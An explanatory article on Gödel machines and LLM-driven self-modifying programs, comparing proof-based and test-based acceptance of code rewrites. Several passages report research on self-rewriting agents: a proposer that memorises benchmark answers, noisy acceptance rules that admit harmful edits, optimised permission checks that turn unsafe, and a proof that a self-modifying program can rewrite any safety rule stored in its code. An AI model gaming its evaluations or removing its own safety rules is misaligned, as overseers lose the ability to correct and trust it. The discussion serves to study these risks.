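# Gödel machines and the shift from formal proof to empirical tests in self-modifying AI

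## Programs that rewrite themselves, and how they decide which changes to keep

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will serve its goal better than leaving the code alone. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. No full Gödel machine exists, but since 2023 researchers have built programs that use language models to rewrite themselves. These programs accept changes based on measured results, without a proof. How each approach decides which changes to keep explains much of the difference in their resource needs, reach and safety.

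### How a program can edit itself

A computer stores programs in the same memory as data, so a program can read its own code like any other file and write back an altered version. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces self-modifying code far back in computer science, when it was used as a substitute for conditional branches. Recent systems make coarser changes to a program that is a folder of files, usually in Python. The program edits the files and then starts a new copy of itself.

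A program can contain a complete description of itself without needing an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Schmidhuber points out that some software includes a program that can print that software. The usual trick is to store one piece of text and use it both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy.

Self-modification here means a change that a program makes to its own code, including the code that proposes or judges further changes. A program can learn from experience without modifying itself in this sense. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, gives the example of Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which improved its play while its learning procedure stayed fixed.

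Any program that rewrites itself has a proposer that suggests changes, an acceptance rule that decides which ones to keep, and an installing step that puts those in place. In a program that sorts lists for users, for example, the proposer might suggest a different sorting routine. The acceptance rule compares it with the current routine, and if the new one does better, the installing step overwrites the old file and restarts the program.

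### What "better" means for the sorting program

To compare the two routines, the program needs a utility function, a formula that scores its performance. Suppose it earns 10 points for each correctly sorted list and loses one point for each second of computing. The candidate routine is a little slower than the current one on short lists but much faster on long ones.

| | Short list | Long list |
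|---|---|---|
| Current routine | 1 second, 9 points | 9 seconds, 1 point |
| Candidate | 1.5 seconds, 8.5 points | 2 seconds, 8 points |

Neither routine scores higher on every list, so the choice depends on which lists will arrive. Expected utility is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If one list in ten is long, the current routine has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 points per request, and the candidate has 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.45. The program should switch, even though the candidate does worse on nine requests out of ten. If only one list in twenty is long, the current routine has 8.6 and the candidate 8.475, so the program should keep the current routine. The two have equal expected utility when one list in fifteen is long.

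### What a proof would have to establish

A formal proof starts from axioms, statements that the system takes as given. Two axioms for the sorting program might be that no request contains more than 10,000 entries and that the computer compares any two entries within a certain time. Schmidhuber gives hardware-level examples, such as the axiom that the counter marking the current instruction goes up by one each cycle unless the program jumps elsewhere.

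A proof is a sequence of statements, each either an axiom or the result of applying a fixed rule of inference to earlier statements. For example, "no request has more than 10,000 entries" and "the candidate sorts any list of up to 10,000 entries within 2 seconds" together imply that the candidate handles every request within 2 seconds. A simple program can check a proof quickly by confirming, line by line, that each step has the right form. Finding a proof can take a very long time, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

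For the sorting program, the proof would need several ingredients:

- For every permitted list, the candidate returns the same entries in the right order.
- On this hardware, the two routines take the times in the table.
- Each request is a long list with probability one in ten.
- The program will run long enough to recover the cost of switching. If installation takes 60 seconds and so costs 60 points, a gain of 0.25 points per request repays it after 240 requests.

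It would have to derive from these that switching now has higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged. Schmidhuber calls this statement the target theorem. The proof need not calculate either utility exactly. In a similar example, Schmidhuber notes that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the negligible time the change takes, whatever the precise gain.

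A valid proof covers every list the axioms allow, including lists nobody has tried, but it doesn't protect against a false axiom. If users begin to send mostly short lists, the third ingredient no longer holds, and the program has installed the worse routine even though the proof was valid.

### What a test on 100 inputs would show

An acceptance test, also called an empirical gate, replaces the proof with a measurement. The program runs both routines on 100 recent requests and keeps the one with the higher average score. The test needs no axioms about the hardware or the share of long lists, because the routines run on the actual computer and the sample provides the mix of list lengths.

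The result is an estimate, however, and it can be wrong. With the times in the table, the candidate wins whenever the sample contains at least seven long lists. Suppose only one request in twenty is actually long, so that the switch would do harm. A random sample of 100 will still contain seven or more long lists about 23% of the time, and the test will then accept a change that is no improvement, which is called a false acceptance. Conversely, if one request in ten is long, the candidate really is better, but about 12% of samples will contain six or fewer long lists, and the program will reject it.

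Rare faults are even harder to catch. A routine that garbles one list in a thousand has a 90% chance of getting through 100 random inputs without an error. A larger sample helps with both problems but takes more computing time, and no finite random sample brings the risk to zero. Like the proof, the test depends on an assumption about the future, but this assumption is implicit in the choice of the 100 requests rather than written down as an axiom.

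The case for testing becomes much stronger once the program includes a language model. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Given the slow sorting routine and a request for a faster one, it can write a candidate within seconds. A scaffold is ordinary code that calls the model, gives it tools and organises its work, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). A short scaffold might ask the model for five sorting routines, time them all and return the fastest. A scaffold that lets the model read, write and run code makes it a coding agent, which could find the sorting file in the program's folder, replace it and fix whatever broke.

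*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is so hard to prove things about such agents. Even when an extra tool seems obviously useful, its effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody knows how to write axioms that capture these effects, but researchers with enough computing time can run the agent and count the tasks it solves.

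Researchers make such counts with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The 100 lists with their correct orderings would make a very small one. A proposer with access to them could submit a routine that stores the 100 correct answers and sorts nothing, and it would get a perfect score. The remedy is to judge the routine on held-out tasks, which are tasks that were not available to the system during the changes. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) did this in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. In one experiment with STOP, an early self-rewriting scaffold, they scored candidates on 20 instances of a puzzle during the run and reported results on 50 others.

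### How errors build up

A bad update to a self-modifying program can damage the part that chooses the next update, whereas in ordinary software it damages one function until somebody repairs it. Suppose the sorting program also uses its sorting routine to rank proposed changes by score, and a new version of the routine mishandles negative numbers. Users who sort lists of names would notice nothing, but the program might rank a change with a negative score, meaning one that makes the program worse, at the top and install it. It would then keep using the faulty routine to choose later changes, including repairs.

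Errors also accumulate when the acceptance rule stays intact, because the program applies it so often. If the proposer offers ten harmful changes in a row, and each has a 23% chance of passing a fresh test of 100 inputs, the chance that at least one passes is 93%.

*PACE*, a paper by the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026), measured this effect in small language models whose written instructions another model kept editing. The program kept any edit that raised its score on a small set of problems, which stayed the same every round. Even when no large improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of those edits brought no improvement on fresh problems, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The models were tiny by current standards and the edits changed only instructions, so the size of the damage may differ in larger systems.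 The same problem should still occur there, because it requires only a noisy score and many comparisons.

A change that is sound when it passes its tests can also become harmful later. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Yunbei Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models speed up programs that check whether a user has permission for an action. A typical speed-up is to store the last answer and check again only when the user's access token changes. Such programs passed every initial test. The researchers then added a rule that let someone further up the chain withdraw permission without changing the token. Of 24 programs that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now behaved unsafely, while the original, slower programs remained correct. A proof would not have prevented this if one of its axioms had been that permissions change only when tokens do.

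The editing models stayed the same throughout, so the outcome depended on the acceptance rule. In a further experiment with 48 runs, programs that selected versions by their old test scores kept an unsafe version in 22 runs, although each of those runs had a correct version in storage. When the researchers recalculated the scores under the new rule, all 48 runs ended with programs that were correct on the original tests, though three were still unsafe on a separate set. The rule for installing a version also mattered in 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running every time, whereas falling back on the original program restored safety every time. The tasks were deliberately simple and the experimenters chose the rule change, so the results show how an error persists, not how often one would arise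 in ordinary use.

### From 1965 to 2026

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but he gave no algorithm for this. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues built learning programs that altered their own way of learning. Their success-story algorithm measured the results and undid any change that was not followed by a higher rate of reward. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, introduced later, in 2003, instead required a proof that a change would be useful before making it. He considered it theoretically much more powerful for that reason.

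With language models, self-modifying programs went back to judging changes by measurement. In STOP (2023), GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote the scaffold that called it, though Zelikman and colleagues stress that the model itself never changed and that this falls short of full recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own code and scored each new version on programming benchmarks. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which version to build on by how well that version's descendants perform.

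Several systems from 2026 change how edits are proposed. In March, *Hyperagents* (Jenny Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the program edit the procedure that generates changes, which the Darwin Gödel Machine had partly fixed by hand, but the program still could not change the evaluation. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), from August, bases some of its edits on comparisons, either of one agent across several tasks or of two agents on the same task. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), from June, goes furthest in changing the evaluation instead, by letting the system modify the evaluator too. A new evaluator takes over only after a check against known correct answers that no evaluator in the system can influence.

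## How the Gödel machine works

In a Gödel machine, one part of the program searches for proofs while another does the ordinary work. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, interviewed Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA who was then working on an implementation. Steunebrink divided the machine into a Solver, which does useful work such as solving a series of tasks, a Searcher, which looks for beneficial changes, and a Scheduler, which runs the two side by side. The Searcher can read and change the code of all three, though at the start any change must meet the proof requirement.

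### The state and the initial program

Schmidhuber treats the machine's entire memory as one string of bits, called the state *s*. Time runs in steps from 1 to *T*, the end of the machine's life, which the designer may or may not know in advance. At each step the hardware carries out one elementary operation. A fixed rule *F* determines the new state from the previous state and from *Env*, the condition of the environment:

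s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

The program, its data and its notes are all stretches of this string, and each stretch has a name.

| Part of *s* | Contents | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| *time* | The number of the current step | The hardware |
| *x* | Input from the environment | The hardware, after a program requests input |
| *y* | Output, such as a control signal for a robot | The running program |
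| *p* | The software: solver, axioms and proof searcher | *switchprog* |
| *switchprog* | A candidate program for rewriting *p* | A proof instruction |
| *proof* | The proof under construction | Proof instructions |
| *switchbit* | 0, or 1 once the machine is going to switch | A proof instruction called check() |

*Switchprog* is a program that can make a small repair to *p* or replace it entirely by overwriting it. A diagram in Schmidhuber's *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) shows which areas of the machine's storage each component can write to. The programs that construct proofs can read widely but write to only a few areas. *Switchprog* can overwrite everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as *time* and *x*.

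The initial software, *p*(1), need not perform well. Its solver, *e*(1), can be any standard learning method. The designer works mainly on the axioms and the proof searcher, because they determine which improvements the machine can find.

### What the machine maximises

The sorting program earned points for each list. A Gödel machine receives a reward *r*, a number that arrives with the input at each step, and its usual utility function is the expected sum of all rewards still to come:

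u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

The symbol E_μ stands for the expected value under a probability distribution μ, which describes how the environment responds to the machine's outputs. The designer may not know μ, but the axioms restrict it to a set *M* of possible distributions. The vertical bar means "given the current state of the machine and its environment".

Many ordinary problems fit this formula. For the problem of finding a short round trip through a network of cities, Schmidhuber sets every reward to zero except the last, which equals 1 divided by the length of the best route found by time *T*. In another example, a robot needs at least one litre of petrol per hour and has to find hidden depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, so maximising expected reward also maximises expected lifetime. The formula covers this case because *T* can depend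 on what the machine does.

The formula also accounts for the time the machine spends searching for proofs. The solver could have earned reward during those steps, and the sum up to *T* reflects that loss without a separate penalty. Designers can choose other utility functions, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time, as long as they can write them in the machine's formal language.

### The axioms

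The proof searcher needs premises about everything that affects this sum. Schmidhuber divides them into six groups:

- **Hardware axioms** describe how each operation changes the state. For a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, they would include the table that determines what the machine writes and where it moves next.
- **Reward axioms** fix the cost of each operation and the value of each input. One of his samples is that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
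- **Environment axioms** limit how the outside world can respond. They can be very weak, for example that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs, or so strong that every input is predictable.
- **Uncertainty and string axioms** supply arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of bits. With them the machine can derive, for example, that a certain input pattern will appear at some moment in the next 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8%.
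- **Initial state axioms** describe the contents of the memory at step 1, including the initial program itself.
- **Utility axioms** define the utility function.

The environment axioms are the hardest for the designer to choose. Stronger assumptions about the world make useful theorems easier to prove, but they are also more likely to be false.

Physical computers also make occasional errors. Schmidhuber suggests treating the hardware as probabilistic, like the environment. The machine would then derive statements that hold with some probability, and no theorem about its own behaviour would be completely certain.

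### How a program can contain its own description

The initial state axioms describe *p*(1) and are also part of it, so they need the trick mentioned earlier, in which a program uses one piece of text both as instructions and as data. A literal list of axioms would not work, because one axiom for each bit of a million-bit program would take up far more than a million bits, and those bits would need axioms of their own.

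Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give the general reason. A finite text cannot contain an exact copy of itself as one of its parts, because a part is shorter than the whole. A program that describes itself therefore has to store a shorter recipe and the machinery for expanding it. An instruction in English can do the same:

> Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

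Anyone who follows this instruction produces the whole line, because the quoted text is written twice, once as plain text and once in quotation marks. A quine is a program that prints its own code in this way.

The same trick works for tasks other than printing. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable method *f* of transforming programs, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), the transformed version of *e*. If *f* turns a program into one that prints that program's code, *e* is a quine. Zhang and his co-authors choose an *f* that simulates a given program for a limited number of steps, which gives them a program that simulates itself.

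To describe its own initial state, a Gödel machine needs only a rule that produces axioms on request. If a proof needs bits 7 to 9 of that state, for example, the rule reconstructs them and supplies an axiom stating that they were 010. From such axioms and the hardware axioms, the machine can derive what its own code will do, including the code searching for the proof.

### Six instructions for writing proofs

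The searcher does not try out proofs one symbol at a time. It generates and runs programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A short technique can write a long proof, just as a loop of three lines can print a thousand lines of text. Each technique starts with an empty *proof* and some scratch space, and it can affect *proof*, *switchprog* and *switchbit* only through six instructions:

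- **get-axiom(n)** adds the *n*th axiom to the proof.
- **apply-rule(k, m, n)** applies the *k*th rule of inference to the *m*th and *n*th theorems in the proof and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those theorems, the machine interrupts the technique.
- **delete-theorem(m)** removes a theorem to free storage. Later steps can no longer refer to it.
- **set-switchprog(m, n)** copies bits *m* to *n* of the scratch space into *switchprog*, which makes them the new candidate.
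- **state2theorem(m, n)** reads bits *m* to *n* of the current state and adds a theorem recording their contents at a particular time.
- **check()** looks for a target theorem at the end of the proof and, if it finds one in time, begins the switch.

The list varies slightly between publications. Schmidhuber, in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, a shorter account from 2005, has five instructions and omits delete-theorem.

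Only get-axiom, apply-rule and state2theorem can add lines to a proof. Get-axiom adds an axiom, apply-rule adds a valid consequence of earlier lines, and state2theorem adds a recorded observation. Deleting a theorem is harmless because anything already derived from it still follows from the axioms. A badly designed proof technique can therefore waste time but cannot produce an invalid step, so the machine does not have to verify the finished proof.

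Suppose a technique fetches the sample axiom that the total reward rises by 3 whenever input bits 17 and 18 are both 1. It then calls state2theorem(17, 18) and obtains the theorem that both bits were 1 at step 7,775,555. It uses apply-rule to combine the axiom and the theorem, and derives that the reward rose by 3 at that step. A proof about a rewrite would need a great many more steps like these.

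State2theorem is the least conventional of the six because it accepts a fact based on observation. The machine could in principle derive the current contents of its memory from the initial state and the hardware axioms, but the proof might have to retrace millions of steps. As Schmidhuber points out, running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. Measurement can therefore supply premises in the proof-based design, but it cannot justify a rewrite on its own.

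A Gödel machine's state can change while the machine is reading it. The counter that marks the current instruction, for example, changes many times during a reading, so any value reported for it would be out of date. The area to be read might also contain the reading procedure's own temporary variables. State2theorem therefore first checks whether the requested bits could change during the reading, and adds no theorem if they could. Because reading takes time, the theorem carries a time stamp. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 yields a theorem about step 7,775,555.

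Steunebrink met this problem when he built Sleight, a programming system meant as a platform for a Gödel machine. He told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning methods usually assume their data do not change, and that this assumption fails when the data include the reasoner's own changing internal state. By default, Sleight pauses a process before another process inspects it. It divides its work into blocks so small that, on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, an inspection could begin at about 50 million points each second.

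### The target theorem and the switch

All this machinery serves to prove statements of one form. In Schmidhuber's notation, the target theorem is:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here *t*₁ is a particular future step, and the sign ⊕ means "with this bit set as follows". Both sides describe the same machine in the same environment at the same moment, except for the value of *switchbit*. It is 1 on the left, so *switchprog* takes over, and 0 on the right, so *p* keeps running and looking for other rewrites. The theorem is true if the left side has the higher expected utility.

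Target theorems differ only in the value of *t*₁. The formula refers to the candidate only through *s*(*t*₁), which includes the contents of *switchprog* at that step. A proof must therefore establish what *switchprog* will contain at *t*₁ as well as what it will do.

The machine needs *t*₁ because proving takes time. A rewrite that is worthwhile at step 8 million might not be at step 900 million, when little time remains for its benefits to outweigh the resources it uses. The technique must set *t*₁ late enough for the proof to be finished by then, and prove the comparison for that moment.

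Once a technique calls check(), the following happens:

1. The instruction tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem.
2. A small routine works out whether there is still time to set *switchbit* before step *t*₁. If there is not, check() ends without effect.
3. If there is, check() sets *switchbit* to 1.
4. It reads *time* again and again until *t*₁ has passed, so that the bit really was 1 at the moment the theorem describes.
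5. It hands control to *switchprog*, which can then rewrite *p*.

In the initial program, nothing else can set *switchbit* or start *switchprog*. This limit and the restrictions on writing proofs guarantee that a valid proof supports the first rewrite.

### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine avoids getting stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist, even though it accepts the first rewrite for which it finds a proof. His Global Optimality Theorem assumes a utility function that the machine can express formally and a consistent set of axioms, meaning one from which no contradiction follows. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine carries out a rewrite through a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

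The proof takes only a few lines because it relies mainly on how the right side of the target theorem is defined. If *switchbit* stays at 0, the machine continues to run *p*, including the searcher, which may find other candidates and switch to one of them. The utility of leaving *p* alone therefore includes the benefit of every later rewrite that *p* would make. If waiting for one of those rewrites were better, the right side would be at least as large as the left, and consistent axioms would not allow a proof that the left is larger. This last step also requires the axioms to be true of the actual machine, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

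A relaxed version of the theorem replaces "higher" (>) with "at least as high" (≥). The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the rewrite will not make things worse, and the theorem guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

The same reasoning leads to Schmidhuber's claim that all meta-levels collapse into one. A program that learns might have a second program to improve its learning method, a third to improve the second, and so on, and each level would need its own standard of success. A Gödel machine applies one standard, its utility function, to all of them. If a rewrite changes the searcher, the new searcher will find different rewrites, which will lead to different rewards before *T*, and the utility function counts those rewards. According to Schmidhuber, this also keeps later changes from being destructive, since the machine makes the first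 change only if it is provably useful for all the later changes it affects.

The collapse removes the need for separate standards, but justifying a new searcher is still difficult because the machine must prove something about rewrites that the new searcher has not yet found. Because utility is an average over possible futures, the machine may accept a new searcher that occasionally makes a harmful change, if it does better on average.

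### A worked example

Suppose the initial solver earns 1 unit of reward per 1,000 steps, and the searcher has found a rewrite that would raise this to 1 unit per 500 steps. The rewrite takes 1 million steps, during which the machine earns no reward, and the machine has 1 billion steps left to run.

If the machine switches, it works at the higher rate for the remaining 999 million steps and earns 999,000,000 ÷ 500 = 1,998,000 units. If the initial solver keeps running to the end, it earns 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000,000 units, so switching seems to be worth almost twice as much.

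This comparison does not prove the target theorem, because the machine might not keep its initial solver to the end. Suppose that after another 10 million steps the searcher would find a second rewrite, which also takes 1 million steps to install but earns 1 unit per 250 steps. A machine that waits for it earns 10,000 units during the search and 989,000,000 ÷ 250 = 3,956,000 units afterwards, or 3,966,000 in total. If the first rewrite deletes the searcher, a machine that switches now never finds the second and earns about half as much.

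The result changes if the rewrite replaces only the solver and leaves the searcher unchanged. After the switch, the machine can still find the second rewrite. The table is based on the assumption that this search takes as many steps as before.

| What happens | Switch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No better rewrite ever turns up | 1,998,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A better one would turn up after 10 million steps; switching deletes the searcher | 1,998,000 | 3,966,000 |
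| A better one would turn up after 10 million steps; switching keeps the searcher | 3,972,000 | 3,966,000 |
| A better one would turn up after 1 million steps; switching keeps the searcher | 3,990,000 | 3,993,000 |

In the last row, waiting is still slightly better. Switching now delays the second, better rewrite by 1 million steps, which loses 4,000 units at 1 unit per 250 steps. It also gains the machine an extra unit for every 1,000 steps until it finds the second rewrite. Switching first is therefore better only if the second rewrite is more than 4 million steps away.

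A proof must therefore put an upper limit on what the unchanged program could achieve. If the rewrite deletes the searcher, this limit must cover everything the old searcher might find during the remaining billion steps. The problem is much smaller if the rewrite keeps the searcher. If the axioms imply that no program can earn more than 1 unit per 250 steps, the delay reduces earnings by at most 4,000 units, however many rewrites follow. The machine then needs to prove only that the old searcher would not complete another rewrite within the next 4 million steps, and that the switch won't slow the search. It may be able to derive both from the searcher's code, for instance from the order in which the searcher tries proof techniques.

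The environment axioms can also limit what the machine could earn by waiting. Suppose they imply that no program can earn more than 1 unit per 500 steps, and that every rewrite takes at least 1 million steps. A machine that waits and then rewrites itself can't earn more than 999,000,000 ÷ 500 = 1,998,000 units, which is exactly what it gets by switching now. This limit is enough for the relaxed theorem, because it shows that switching now is at least as good as waiting. For the strict version, the proof must also show that a machine that waits spends at least some time earning at the lower rate.

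Schmidhuber likewise expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He gives an example that uses the relaxed theorem. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should set off now, so it makes that small change to its plans and leaves the details for later.

### Optimal compared with what?

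The theorem does not guarantee that the machine finds the best program, though the word "globally" suggests otherwise. In the example, suppose the rewrite that earns 1 unit per 250 steps exists, but the old searcher would need another 900 million steps to find it. If the machine waits, it earns 900,000 units before the switch and 99,000,000 ÷ 250 = 396,000 afterwards, a total of 1,296,000. If it switches now to the slower program, it earns 1,998,000. Switching now is therefore globally optimal in the theorem's sense, even if it deletes the searcher and the machine never gets the better program.

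Schmidhuber acknowledges that the theorem expresses optimality relative to the initial searcher the designer chooses. A poor searcher makes the condition easier to meet, because if it is unlikely to find anything else, waiting is worth little and a modest rewrite is enough to beat it. Two machines with the same goal but different searchers can therefore make quite different rewrites that are both globally optimal in the theorem's sense.

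The guarantee also depends on the axioms and the utility function. As in the sorting example, the machine can install a worse program if its proof is valid but rests on a false axiom. If the designer's utility function rewards the wrong behaviour, the machine becomes better at that behaviour. Even with correct axioms and a sensible goal, the proof only covers the average over possible futures, so the old program might have done better in the future that actually occurs.

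Within these limits, the theorem shows that a Gödel machine with true axioms will not take a small improvement now if it could expect more by continuing its search.

### Every part of the software can change

The proof requirement is a feature of the initial program. The searcher, the axioms, check() and the form of the target theorem are all stored in *p*, and *switchprog* can overwrite them like any other code. In one of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber describes, the machine only changes how it divides its time between solving and searching. It might also revise the solver to run experiments, if the expected value of the information exceeds the value of the resources used to get it. It could add theorems it has already proved to its axioms to avoid proving them again. With 100 years to run and a hard enough problem, it might spend the first ten building faster hardware.

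Schmidhuber expects most Gödel machines to keep searching for proofs and to change the proof searcher only by speeding up parts of it or reordering what it tries. In some environments, though, a machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. It may then delete the searcher altogether, since searching would only take up time.

The machine can also change its utility function, but according to Schmidhuber it must first prove the replacement useful under the present function. It therefore could not cheat by adopting a function that gives enormous rewards for doing nothing, because doing nothing would earn few rewards under the present function. It might still adopt a different function, for example one that leads to the same decisions but takes less time to compute.

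The machine can also replace its acceptance rule, but only under the same condition. Suppose a candidate would replace the proof requirement with a test on 100 inputs. Before the switch, the machine would have to prove that its expected utility is higher with the test, taking into account the harmful changes the test would sometimes let through. After the switch, it would need no further proofs.

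In the 2005 paper, Schmidhuber writes that the optimality argument depends on the machine being able to modify all of its software. He contrasts this with earlier designs by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose proof searchers were fixed and so could never make themselves faster.

This openness creates a safety risk. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues prove that in a self-modifying program of the kind they define, some sequence of changes can rewrite any safety rule stored in the code. The evaluating part of the program cannot reliably protect the rule, because that part can be rewritten too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that only something outside the program, such as hardware it cannot write to, can protect a rule unconditionally. Their proof shows only that such changes are possible. A Gödel machine would still need to prove that dropping the rule raises its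 utility, so the rule is safe only as long as the utility function allows no such proof.

Gödel machines have proved hard to implement. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementations existed yet and that building one would probably require a thoughtful choice of initial axioms and proof searcher. By 2013, Steunebrink thought the problem of letting a program inspect itself at any moment was solved. He told Muehlhauser that he was encoding the system's operating rules in a program that the system itself runs. He did not yet know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about code that is running, has limited resources and contains the theorem prover itself.

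## What it costs to search for proofs

A Gödel machine depends on the proof searcher its designer gave it until its first rewrite. Schmidhuber proposes Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS) and proves that its running time is of the best possible order. The guarantee is correct, but it leaves out a constant factor that can be large enough to make even the first useful proof impractical to find.

### How the search divides its time

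BIOPS cannot know in advance which proof technique will succeed, so it runs many of them and gives each a share of the time. The shares come from a probability distribution P, which the designer chooses. P(w) is the prior probability of technique *w*, a guess made before the search about how likely *w* is to be useful. In the simplest case all instructions count as equally likely. If the language has *K* instructions and *w* consists of *l*(*w*) of them, then

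P(w) = K^(−l(w))

With 16 possible instructions, a technique of length 2 has a probability of 1/256, and each further instruction divides this by 16. No complete technique may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the sum of all the probabilities at or below 1 even though there are infinitely many techniques.

The search runs in phases, numbered *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase *i* it does the following:

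1. It selects every technique with a probability of at least 2^(−i).
2. It runs each of them for at most 2^i × P(w) steps, and stops earlier if the technique finishes or causes an error such as a division by zero.
3. After each run it undoes whatever the technique wrote in the scratch space.

Each new phase doubles every technique's allowance and admits some less probable techniques. A technique can interrupt this routine only by calling check().

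Suppose there are only four techniques. A has probability 1/2, B has 1/4, and C and D have 1/8 each. D would prove a target theorem in 4 steps, while the others would run forever without success.

| Phase | Steps for A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

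D succeeds in phase 5, when the search has used 60 steps, 15 times as many as D needs alone. BIOPS restarts every technique in each phase, but the allowances double, so the first four phases together took only 28 steps, fewer than the fifth.

A proof technique can read the machine's current state, so it may write a different proof, or fail, when the search runs it again later. Schmidhuber's bound therefore applies only to techniques that work no matter when they start.

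### Where the constant hides

Let *w* be a technique that needs *f* steps to prove a target theorem. It succeeds in the first phase in which its allowance, 2^i × P(w), is at least *f*. Since 2^i doubles with each phase, 2^i is still below 2f/P(w) in that phase. The shares add up to at most 1, so each phase takes at most 2^i steps. The phases up to and including this one therefore take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2^i steps, which is less than twice 2^i. The whole search needs fewer than 4f/P(w) steps, plus the time for undoing, which is not much longer than the time for running.

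Computer scientists write this as O(f/P(w)), where the O leaves out constant factors such as the 4. Schmidhuber then considers a series of tasks of increasing difficulty *k* and a technique that handles each in *f*(*k*) steps. Since P(w) does not depend on *k*, he counts 1/P(w) as a constant too, and the bound becomes O(f(k)).

For example, suppose a technique takes k² steps on a problem of difficulty k and has a prior probability of one in a billion. At difficulty 1,000, the technique alone needs 1 million steps, and the search needs about 10^15. At difficulty 10,000, the figures are 100 million and 10^17. Both grow by a factor of 100 because both are O(k²), but the search remains a billion times slower. This factor matters for a Gödel machine because its lifetime is limited and its utility depends on every step it uses.

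BIOPS is still a great improvement on listing all proofs in order of length. If each line of a 1,000-line proof could be any of 100 possibilities, there would be 10^2000 candidates. When a loop of 30 instructions can write the same proof, BIOPS only has to find the loop. It is also within a small constant factor of what Schmidhuber calls bias-optimal. A bias-optimal searcher succeeds whenever some technique can find a proof within its prior probability times the total search time. No method could give every technique a larger share of the time than this.

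### A technique of 30 instructions

Suppose the language has 16 instructions, and the shortest successful technique is 30 instructions long and runs for 1 million steps. Its prior probability is 1 in 16^30, or about 1 in 1.3 × 10^36, so the search takes about 1.3 × 10^42 steps. At 10^18 steps per second, roughly the rate at which the largest supercomputers do arithmetic, the search would take 4 × 10^16 years, about 3 million times the age of the universe.

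This figure assumes that each technique runs for all its allotted steps. Many would crash immediately, so the real search might be shorter. But to finish within a year, it could run only one in every 4 × 10^16 of those steps.

Thirty instructions is not much for a proof about a rewrite. Get-axiom and apply-rule need numbers as arguments, and the technique has to spend further instructions on calculating them. The cost rises steeply with length:

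| Length of technique | Steps to find it | Time at 10^18 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 instructions | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1 second |
| 16 instructions | 1.8 × 10^25 | 7 months |
| 20 instructions | 1.2 × 10^30 | 38,000 years |
| 30 instructions | 1.3 × 10^42 | 4 × 10^16 years |

A technique's running time affects the search much less than its length does. A technique that runs for 1 billion steps instead of 1 million takes 1,000 times as long to find, while one with just three more instructions takes about 4,000 times as long.

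### What a better prior would change

The prior in this example amounts to typing instructions at random. If P instead depended on the instructions so far and gave the right next one a probability of 1/4 every time, the search would need 1.2 × 10^24 steps, or 13 days on the same computer. With a probability of 1/2, it would need about 10^15 steps, which an ordinary processor running a billion steps per second would finish in 12 days.

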